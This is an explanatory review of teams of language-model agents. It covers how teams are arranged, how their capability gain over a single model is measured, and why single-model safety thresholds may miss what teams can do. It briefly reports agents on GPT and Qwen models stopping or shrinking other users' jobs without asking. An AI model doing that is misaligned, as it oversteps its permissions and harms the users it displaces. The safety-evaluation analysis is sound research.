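# Teams of language-model agents and the risk thresholds set for single models

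## What does it mean for a team of agents to exceed its component model?

An agent team is a group of AI agents that work on one task and share information. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out plans. According to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a comparison by the benchmarking company Vals AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both ship built-in support for agent teams. ChatGPT's "ultra" setting also uses a team of agents, according to OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026).

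Safety testing developed around single models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reported that its contributors knew of no security tests of leading models that went beyond individual systems. Whether a single-model test remains informative once the model works in a team depends on how much the team adds, which varies considerably with what counts as a team and what it is compared with.

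### From model to agent to team

A language model alone takes in text and returns text. To have it carry out tasks, engineers run it in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the "harness" and the software that supplies tools, memory and planning aids the "scaffold". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code that connects them to the model, and this broader sense is more convenient.

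Suppose a company uses one agent to search the code of its online shop for security faults. The agent opens a file, guesses that the login page mishandles passwords, runs a test, reads the result and moves on to the next file. Everything it reads and does goes into one running record, which the model uses to choose each step. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words, so the company can limit the work by setting a token budget, the total amount of text the agent may read and write. The budget is a rough measure of the computation spent.

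A model's score always depends on its scaffold and budget. OpenAI ran its GPT‑5.6 Sol model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, and it scored 13.3% with the standard scaffold. When the engineers let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, it scored 38.3%, still as a single agent, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. A team with a better scaffold can therefore outscore its component model even if teamwork contributes nothing.

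In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-agent from multi-agent systems by counting the places where reasoning happens. A single-agent system has one "reasoning locus", where all perception, planning and action run through one sequential loop controlled by one running copy of a model. An agent with a code scanner, a web browser and an instruction to re-read its own work is therefore still one agent. Five copies of the same model count as five agents, because each keeps its own record and has seen different files. Kim and colleagues formally describe any agent system by its set of agents, the environment they share, which agents can message which others, and the policy for directing them and combining their results.

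The distinction between a single agent and a team is less clear when a tool contains its own language model. If the code scanner plans, acts and observes in its own loop, the system has two loci and is a team, even though the user sees a single assistant.

### Four ways to arrange five agents

Kim and colleagues compare four arrangements, which differ in who exchanges information with whom.

In the *independent* arrangement, each of the five agents searches the shop's code without seeing the others' notes, and a last step pools their lists of faults. Kim and colleagues have that step join the lists without voting or checking, so any difference from a single agent comes from searching in parallel. This is hardly a team under the definition that Reid and colleagues use, which requires that agents can affect what the others do or know. It is best thought of as a control that a real team has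 to beat. Some very large deployments may be closer to this arrangement than they look. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of parallel agents on open mathematical problems remarked that training agents together easily ends with each of them working alone.

In a team made up of a *lead agent with subagents* (Kim and colleagues say "centralized"), the lead agent might look over the code, assign the login pages to one subagent and the payment system to another, collect their reports, and perhaps send them out for another round. In OpenAI's documentation for its GPT‑6 Astra model, the main agent has tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. Each subagent has its own context, and up to six run at once by default. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which separate subagents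 check security, test coverage, style and architecture. If the security subagent finds a flaw that affects the architecture subagent's work, the lead agent has to pass this on, and it may not see that the flaw matters there.

A *peer team* ("decentralized") has no lead. All five agents see the whole task and message each other over several rounds until they agree. In a similar design, which Anthropic calls shared state, the agents read and write a common store, so if one agent notes a weak password check, the agent working on payments can see the note at once. The *hybrid* has a lead agent but also allows some direct messages between subagents. Anthropic uses "agent teams" more narrowly than usual, only for long-lived workers that keep their context across many assignments.

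These arrangements make different numbers of model calls. If each agent takes up to 20 steps, a single agent makes about 20 calls and five independent agents make about 100. By Kim and colleagues' formula, a lead agent that sends out five subagents for three rounds makes about 300, as does a peer team that talks for three rounds. A company that compares its one agent with its team of five, and lets each run until it finishes, may be comparing 20 calls with 300.

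### Uplift, and the baseline it depends on

Capability uplift is the difference between what the team scores and what its best member scores alone:

uplift = score of the team − highest score of any component model run alone

AI developers also use "uplift" for the help a model gives to a human, which is a different quantity. Units can also cause confusion, because Kim and colleagues report gains as a percentage of the single agent's score. A rise from 0.349 to 0.631 on a finance benchmark is +80.8% by their measure and 28 points by the formula above.

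Saying that a team exceeds its component model "run alone" leaves open which comparison is meant. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), teams that learned from earlier collaborations how to divide roles and when to speak averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. How impressive that is depends on which of three comparisons one picks.

| Compared with | Accuracy | Team's margin |
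|---|---|---|
| The strongest member | 48.8% | 17.9 points |
| The same member with computation matched to the team's | 58.7% | 8.0 points |
| A perfect router over the members' separate answers | 59.0% | 7.7 points |

More than half of the 17.9-point gap disappears when the strongest member can use as much computation as the team, so that part doesn't require teamwork. One simple way to use the extra computation is self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Another is to let one agent reason for longer, an option Vals AI recommends comparing with a team.

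The perfect router is a hypothetical selector that sees all the members' separate answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one. A team can beat it only by solving some problems that no member solved independently. Beating it is stronger evidence of teamwork than the first row provides, but it is not conclusive, because further independent attempts by the members would also raise the router's score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* draws a similar but more general distinction between emergent behaviour, which none of the parts shows individually, and mere accumulation.

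Matching the budgets is tricky in practice. Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total number of steps as a single agent. The totals are fair, but each agent in the team gets only a small share of the steps. The study's results, which vary enormously from task to task, partly reflect this.

A team can also be compared with a stronger model. If five copies of a cheap model find 25 faults in the shop's code and one copy of an expensive model finds 30, the team has positive uplift over its component but is still the worse choice. This comparison is useful for judging danger, because a team of weak models that only matches a stronger model adds little to what people can already do, provided that they have access to the stronger model and that it works under the same safeguards.

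The right baseline depends on the question. To learn whether coordination itself helps, one needs to compare a team with a single agent on an equal compute budget. To learn whether a safety test gave too low a figure, one should compare the team with whatever the testers actually ran, even if that was a single agent on a small budget. A team's added capability poses the same risk whether it comes from coordination or from more computation. The distinction still matters to testers, because they can find the gain from computation by giving one agent a larger budget, but they have to test a team to find the gain from coordination.

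### A higher score, a faster finish, a new task

A team can be better than its component model in three ways. It can succeed more often, it can finish sooner, or it can do something the model could not do before. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a formula that helps to tell their consequences apart. They estimate the yearly harm from one route of attack as

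expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A higher score acts on the middle term. For attacks with several stages, Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of the stages, so modest gains compound. An attack with five stages that each succeed 80% of the time works about 33% of the time. Raise each stage to 90% and the figure is 59%. (These numbers are only arithmetic. A benchmark score is a proxy for success against real targets, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own parameter values as illustrative.)

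Working faster mostly lets a team make more attempts. Five agents that split up the shop's code can finish in an afternoon what takes one agent two days, and then start on the next shop. But an attacker gets the same increase in volume by running five separate agents on five shops, with no coordination. A team's speed does matter in a race, for instance when an intruder has found a fault and an engineer is trying to repair it.

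The third gain, which one might call reach, is the ability to complete a stage of an attack that a single model cannot. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so if one stage has no chance, neither does the attack. A team that can complete that stage can make the attack possible. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, where agents that shared a common directory reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. The paper adds that independent agents may do better when computation is limited.

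A team can have reach, meaning it can do tasks its component model can't, even if its average score is lower. Suppose a team attempts 100 tasks, fails three easy ones that the model would have got right, and solves two that the model never solves. Its uplift is minus one point, but it can do two new things. A claim of reach needs many solo attempts behind it, because a model that rarely succeeds can look incapable. A model that succeeds on 2% of its tries will usually fail every test in a handful, but its chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so an attacker who can recognise a success doesn't need a team.

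### The worry about thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. As Anterola and colleagues describe, several leading AI companies have published such thresholds in their safety frameworks, under international commitments made in Seoul that refer to risks from "a model or system". A model that falls below a threshold on its own may be part of a team that crosses it. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs tighter controls once it can exploit half of the faults in a test set of programs. The model alone exploits 40%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. A customer then runs a team of five agents built on the model, and the team exploits 55%. The test of the model was accurate, but the customer is now using a system above the threshold without the tighter controls.

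Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that a group of agents can have an ability that none of its members has. Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis in code, and a lead agent, which they call an orchestrator, assembles the result. The example is weaker than it looks because each agent has a different tool. One agent with all three tools might well write the same report, in which case the team has exceeded each agent as configured but not the model. Their practical suggestion, to track the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can do alongside what individual agents can do, still holds despite this objection.

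*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a theoretical model of agent populations in which an operator can push a group into a more capable state by improving only the routing and communication between agents. Because the agents themselves do not change, testing each one separately would not detect the improvement. This is a prediction from the model, not a measurement of deployed systems.

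Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They mean mainly that a group can fail where its members would not, because errors spread and agents misunderstand each other. The worry about thresholds is different, namely that a team may be more capable than its component model.

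*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described the whole subject as quite speculative in early 2025. The results of Zou and of Park and colleagues have since made part of it concrete, though on mathematics, physics and puzzles, which are not dangerous in themselves. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. A tester can in principle examine a whole team as if it were one larger agent. The shortcut of testing only the members works if "below the threshold" is compositional, and Zou's figures show how it can fail. If the threshold were 55% accuracy on the benchmarks Zou used, the strongest member would fall below it at 48.8%, but a tester who gave that member the team's computation would see 58.7% and catch the problem. If the threshold were 60%, the member would pass as safe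 even with the larger budget, while the team, at 66.7%, would exceed it.

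## How can a team do what no member does alone, and what does teamwork cost?

The gains from extra computation and from teamwork come from a few mechanisms, most of which can be understood with simple probability. Some work just as well for one agent given more computation, while others require at least two agents.

### Repeated attempts and a checker

The plainest way to gain is to try again. If an agent searching the online shop's code finds a particular fault with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then at least one of n tries succeeds with probability

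1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, a single try nearly always fails, but at least one of 45 tries succeeds 90% of the time. One agent can make all 45 tries if it has a checker, a procedure that recognises a right answer. For a security fault, the checker can be a program that carries out the attack and shows whether it works. Without a checker, the company can't tell which of the 45 answers are right, and only about two of them are.

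The 5% has to be the chance on the task in question, whereas a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. If half the tasks are impossible for the model and it has a 10% chance on each of the others, its average is still 5%, but 45 tries solve only about 50% of the tasks, which is nearly all of the possible ones. A tester therefore can't predict from a single-try score how much repetition will help, and has to run each task many times. Park and colleagues did this for ARC-AGI-3, running a single agent 64 times on every game. If s of n runs succeed, the chance that a random draw of k runs contains a success is 1 − C(n−s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. On a game called FT09 the agent won 6 of its 64 runs, or 9.4%, which gives a 25.9% chance of at least one success in three runs and a 39.9% chance in five.

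Most checkers are imperfect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points to unit tests (short programs that run the code on sample inputs) and models acting as judges, both of which pass some wrong answers. Say a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the agent stops at the first answer that gets through. However many tries it has, its chance of ending with a right answer cannot exceed

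p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p at 5% and f at 10%, the ceiling is 34%. Cutting f to 1% raises it to 84%. The 45 tries that gave 90% with a perfect checker give only 34% when f is 10%, and another thousand tries would add almost nothing.

Having several judges vote can help. If three judges each independently accept a wrong answer 20% of the time, their majority accepts it only 10% of the time. But a more persuasive wrong answer that fools each judge 60% of the time gets past a majority of three 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that this can happen when judges share blind spots. It also reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often, so a checker's error rate needs to be measured again whenever the answering model changes.

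### Checking between steps

An attack with ten steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Running the whole attack up to three times raises this to 29%. If instead a checker examines each step and the agent may try each step up to three times, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and all ten succeed 92% of the time. This also takes fewer steps, about 12 on average against about 27 for repeating the whole attack, because the agent repeats only the steps that failed.

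The checker's quality matters even more here than with whole attempts, because a missed error spoils everything after it. A checker that misses one wrong step in five lowers the 92% to 59%.

When a program can check the work, a single agent gets the full benefit of checking. A second agent becomes useful when checking requires judgement, because it hasn't followed the reasoning that led to the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied far less when a lead agent reviewed its subagents' work than when the work was pooled without review. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it reviews may still miss the same error.

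### Separate contexts and specialisation

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the shop's code is too long for one window, a lead agent can give each of five subagents a fifth of it and receive five short reports. The team has then read far more than one agent could hold, and the lead's own record stays short. A single agent can get some of the same benefit by summarising its notes as it goes. OpenAI's engineers allowed this, among other things, when they raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's score without a second agent.

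*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first complete formal proof, published two months earlier, took dozens of agents. Formal proofs suit teams unusually well because they break into smaller results that agents can prove in separate contexts, and a proof-checking program tests every line with near-perfect reliability.

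Specialisation works when team members succeed on different problems. If one model solves 60 problems out of 100, another solves 50, and they have 35 in common, the two together can solve 75, provided that something picks the right answer each time. Copies of one model overlap much more in what they solve, so their differences have to come from their tools, their instructions or what each has read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a vulnerability search in which identical agents built their own tools and came to concentrate on particular kinds of fault. Assigning roles seems to do less, as it made little difference when Anthropic had agents build a game.

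### Shared discoveries

If an attack depends on three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 20% chance of making each one in the time available, an agent working alone makes all three 0.8% of the time. Five agents working separately have a 4% chance that at least one of them makes all three. If the five share what they find, each discovery needs to be made only once. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the team has a 30% chance of making all three. Matching that would take about 45 agents working separately. A team of three succeeds 12% of the time, which about 15 separate agents could match, so the advantage grows with the size of the team. This is the clearest way a team can do what no member does alone, because in most of its successes no single agent made all three discoveries.

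The arithmetic assumes that agents recognise a good discovery and pass it on intact. Park and colleagues built their teams to make both likely. Identical agents wrote timestamped findings to a shared log, and each had to claim an approach that no other agent had claimed. Their instructions were to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of their own. On ARC-AGI-3, whose games have six to ten levels that build on one another, three communicating Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents matched 13 independent ones, and five matched 33.

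No single agent won the game LP85 in 64 solo runs, while teams of five won 65% of their 20 runs. The solo chance may not be zero, since an agent with a 4.6% chance of winning each run would still fail 64 times in a row about one time in 20. But at least one of five such agents working separately would win only about 21% of the time, so bad luck in the solo runs is a poor explanation for the teams' 65%.

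The gains were narrow, though. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and on seven games they got slightly less far than the best of five separate agents. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because stronger models, such as GPT‑6 Astra, now succeed so easily on this benchmark that they would leave no room to measure a gain. Communication also hurt more than it helped until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where an agent has little reliable way to tell which partial solution is better, a pair of communicating agents beat one attempt but not two separate attempts.

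### Parallel speed

A team can also finish sooner, within a limit that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction F of the work can proceed in parallel and the rest must happen in sequence, n agents finish faster by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − F) + F/n)

When a fifth of the work must be done in sequence (say, mapping the shop's code at the start and merging the reports at the end), ten agents are at most 3.6 times as fast as one. No team can be more than five times as fast, because the sequential fifth takes the same time however many agents there are.

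The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for it by multiplying n by an efficiency E between 0 and 1. If ten agents lose half their effort to messages and waiting, E is 0.5 and the speed-up drops from 3.6 to 2.8. The formula is a rough guide because it treats E as fixed, but in practice E may fall as a team grows and its members have more to tell each other.

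*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents, each team with 20 small programming jobs. In the most parallel version, 18 of the jobs were independent of one another, and in the most sequential version, 16 depended on others. More parallel versions sped up more, as the law predicts, and the most sequential gained almost nothing. Even the most parallel version sped up only about 2.2 times, which is below the law's bound, although the researchers had assigned the work in advance and left the agents little to negotiate. GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, analysed separately, did not fall significantly below the bound.

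### What gets lost between agents

Agents on a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of the information. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

Anthropic measured how much accuracy a team can lose when its members hold different facts, using a test borrowed from research on human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two companies to invest in, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, and each agent also holds some of the facts that reveal the better one. A single agent with all the facts chooses correctly nearly 100% of the time. Over 400 rounds per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Claude Mythos 5, and 17–36% of the time in groups running the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach that majority 31% of the time (a two-two tie is not a majority),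 so the other models' groups did little better than chance at best, and the worst did worse than chance. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models lose less accuracy when the facts are split among a team, though they still lose some.

Messages can also pass on mistakes. If a lead agent builds a plan on five reports that are each right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. The lead could catch some of the errors by questioning the reports, but *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. In *CooperBench*, a test of cooperation between coding agents, success fell by 30% on average when agents worked together instead of individually. Their messages were often vague, inaccurate or badly timed. Agents also broke commitments and misjudged their partners'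 plans.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used records from seven popular systems to sort such breakdowns into 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The study's models, including GPT‑4 and Claude 3, are several generations old, so how often each type occurs has probably changed. However, the 2026 experiments still produced examples from every group.

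### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, and majority voting relies on independent errors. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if something in the model's training leads every copy to the same wrong answer on 15% of questions, the majority is right only about 85% of the time, even when each copy is still right 80% of the time overall. A vote among a thousand copies does no better.

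Anthropic's experiments show how alike such copies can be. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game together, 18 gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another run, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and over half set out to build either a ray tracer (a program that renders realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

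A drawback of teamwork is duplicated work. If five agents each pick one of ten files at random, they will cover about four different files. If they share a model whose habits lead them all to pick the login page, they will cover only one. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these five, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

Discussion can make the sameness worse by leading all the agents to settle on the first plausible idea. Lattimer and colleagues, who call this an "idea basin", tried to avoid it on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Independent agents running GPT‑6.1 Sol solved 35% of them and a team of four solved 57%. A third system solved 78%. It worked in phases, kept exploring alternative lines of reasoning, and had a team check each promising answer. With only 23 problems,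 each one changes the score by more than four points, but the third system solved ten more than the independent agents did.

### Conflict over shared resources

Agents also interfere with each other when they share a budget, calendar or code. To study this in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and ran up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in them. In each scenario, they compared one agent serving every user with a group in which each user had their own agent, with or without a way to send messages.

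The single agent did better in all four environments. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible plan. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got a timely appointment and the patient moved to make room got a new one.

| What the agents share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages | The same group after the best fix |
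|---|---|---|---|
| A research lab's overnight token budget | 64% | 30% | Beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| A queue for adding code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In the research lab, groups without messages reached only 7%. Messages helped, but adding agents made results worse because many of them never acted. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so groups that didn't interfere may have scored lower as a result.

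The clinic results suggest that lack of information isn't the only reason teams fail. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's agents missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Often the agents had chosen to offer a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages (81.0% against 69.5%), though in both versions they could read shared patient notes.

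Most of the fixes were simple. In the clinic, three added instructions (insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller, book before ending the call) helped the group outperform the single agent. In the code queue, Opus 5's agents needed no leader once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Much of what looked like an inability to cooperate was missing direction, so a poor score from a badly instructed team is weak evidence about what the same model could do in a well-run one. These groups also had no common goal. Agents attacking one target would share a goal and avoid some of the conflict, although the hidden-information test shows that a common goal doesn't prevent every failure.

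In the fourth environment, where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the groups did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in context when ordering only 47–67% of the time, because agents could order before new messages reached them. Giving one agent sole control of the checkout barely helped. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 45.5%.

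## Does a team beat one agent when both spend the same?

Most of the mechanisms in the previous section use tokens, so a team that outscores one agent may have done so only by using more of them. An equal-budget comparison rules that out by letting the single agent use as many tokens as the team. The results so far mostly favour the single agent, though teams have won by wide margins on some tasks.

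### 260 configurations under one budget

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, running each model alone and in the four team arrangements (independent agents, a lead agent with subagents, a peer team and the hybrid). Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks, so the study has 260 configurations instead of 270. All configurations used the same tools and prompts. A typical team had three agents, plus a lead where the arrangement needed one.

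| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: an analyst's questions about companies | 34.9% | 63.1%, lead agent (+80.8%) | about 55%, independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across many documents | 31.8% | 34.7%, peer team (+9.2%) | about 21%, independent (−35%) |
| Workbench: office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4%, peer team (+5.6%) | about 56%, independent (−11%) |
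| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2.1%) | 44.4%, independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft: crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39.1%) | 17.0%, independent (−70.0%) |

The changes in brackets are relative to the single agent's score. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, independent agents roughly matched the single agent's 34.4%, while a lead agent with subagents scored 27.8%. Averaged over all the results, teams scored 0.3% lower than the single agent, but individual results varied widely.

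PlanCraft shows how a team can lose so badly. To make a stone wall, one agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the grid and crafts the wall. A lead agent assigned the recipe lookup to one subagent, the inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third subagent did necessary work, and the messages used budget that the team needed for thinking.

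The finance questions split into parts. One subagent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead merged their findings. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and covered them thinly. Communication explains only part of the gain. Three independent agents, which exchanged no messages, scored about 55%, and that accounts for roughly 20 of the lead-agent team's 28 extra points.

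The budgets were also only partly matched. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt on average, but the single agent took 7.2 turns and the lead-agent team took 27.7. Across all six benchmarks, the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token. This implies that the team used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens favour teams, which makes their losses on PlanCraft more convincing and their win on Finance Agent less so.

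### How firm is the 45% pattern?

Kim and colleagues' best-known claim is that teams stop helping once one agent already succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 scores, in which the value of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × B

Here B is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. The expression falls to zero at B = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a raw score of about 45%.

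Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the crossing anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second initially had a p-value of 0.004, meaning that luck alone would produce a pattern this strong about 4 times in 1,000. But configurations on the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 of them provide less evidence than 260 independent experiments would. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, p rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

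They still call saturation their most robust finding because another term, the single agent's score by itself, passes the correction. That term is positive, which shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. This is a different claim from saturation.

Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. But each pair had only 20 tasks, so a score could easily be off by 20 points. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated a check of this size and found that even a real and fairly strong decline would produce 15 matches out of 16 only 4% of the time, so luck probably contributed to the result.

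Small samples can also, by chance, create the pattern being tested. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its score may fall below 45%, and a team with average luck then appears to help. A lucky run has the opposite effect.

When a single agent scores 95% on a benchmark, a team can improve on it by at most five points. That limit comes from the benchmark, and the same agent will score far lower on harder tasks. A strong model may therefore have as much to gain from a team on hard tasks as a weak model has on easier ones.

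### What an R² of 0.373 and an 87% success rate mean

R² compares a formula's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. A formula that does no better than that scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Kim and colleagues' full formula scored 0.373 on configurations that were not used to fit it, so its typical error was still about 79% (√0.627) as large as the error from guessing the average.

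Most of that modest success has little to do with teamwork. A version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding the measurements of coordination and the interactions behind the 45% figure raised this by 0.013. By the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the full formula with 20 parameters did worse than a simpler one with ten.

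The formula does better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best of the five for 87% of unseen configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula that uses only the model's ability. An unseen configuration is a new combination of model, benchmark and arrangement, but the formula was fitted to results from other models on the same benchmark. This supports using the formula to choose an arrangement for a familiar kind of task, but not to predict how much a team will gain or what will happen on a new kind of task.

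Kim and colleagues gave the formula a harder test on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT‑5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a score of 56%. The hybrid scored 39–44%, and for each model a lead-agent team or a peer team did better. The formula's main information about a model is its score on a general intelligence index, and all three score 75, so its predictions for them were identical. Alone, GPT‑5.2 scored 45%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 36% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34%. The best team for each model scored 48–50%, a gain of 14 points for each Gemini model and three for GPT‑5.2.

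### Do unchecked teams make 17 times as many errors?

The study estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work failures cause as they spread. By this estimate, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for peer teams, 5.1 for the hybrid, and 4.4 for a team whose lead agent checks the work.

The difference in failed tasks is far smaller. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. In a regression that includes the other measurements, error amplification has no detectable effect on the score.

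Checking seems to reduce some kinds of mistake. Answers from lead-agent teams omitted a relevant fact established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents, and contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 16.8%. The hybrid, which has the most elaborate communication, also made a new kind of error, in which agents misread each other or clashed over who does what. These made up 12.4% of its errors.

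### Teams that software designs

Kim and colleagues chose their arrangements by hand. Other researchers have written software that designs the team, picking the agents, writing their roles and deciding how to combine their answers. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six of these systems against self-consistency with five samples per question. They reported each system's cost but did not match the budgets. The table gives their results for GPT‑5.

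| Test | Self-consistency | Best automatic team | Teams ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) | 0 of 6 |
| HLE-Maths: very hard mathematics | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) | 5 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Lite: repairing software | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) | 0 of 6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) | 0 of 6 |
| SMFR: a purpose-built puzzle about share prices | 57.0% ($478) | 63.0% ($910) | 2 of 6 |

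Most of the teams that lost to a single agent also spent more, often about ten times as much and in a few cases about twenty. Losing despite spending more is stronger evidence against teams than losing with equal spending. But these figures slightly overstate the cost of using a team, because they include the search for a good design, which a company could do once and reuse.

The paper's summary that such teams "consistently underperform" goes too far, because two teams beat self-consistency at about the same or lower cost. On HLE-Maths with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a system called MaAS solved 58 of 168 problems for $249, while self-consistency solved 44 for $244. On GPQA Diamond with the same model, another system, DyLAN, answered 145 of 166 questions correctly, while self-consistency answered 138 and cost more. Both results come from a single run.

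Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined why the teams did so poorly. DyLAN gives its agents roles and lets them debate, but with GPT‑5 the agents agreed at once on more than 90% of questions. Replacing the expert roles with copies of a plain "assistant" raised accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%. AFlow searches for the best workflow, but 7 of the 14 it settled on just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency with fewer samples.

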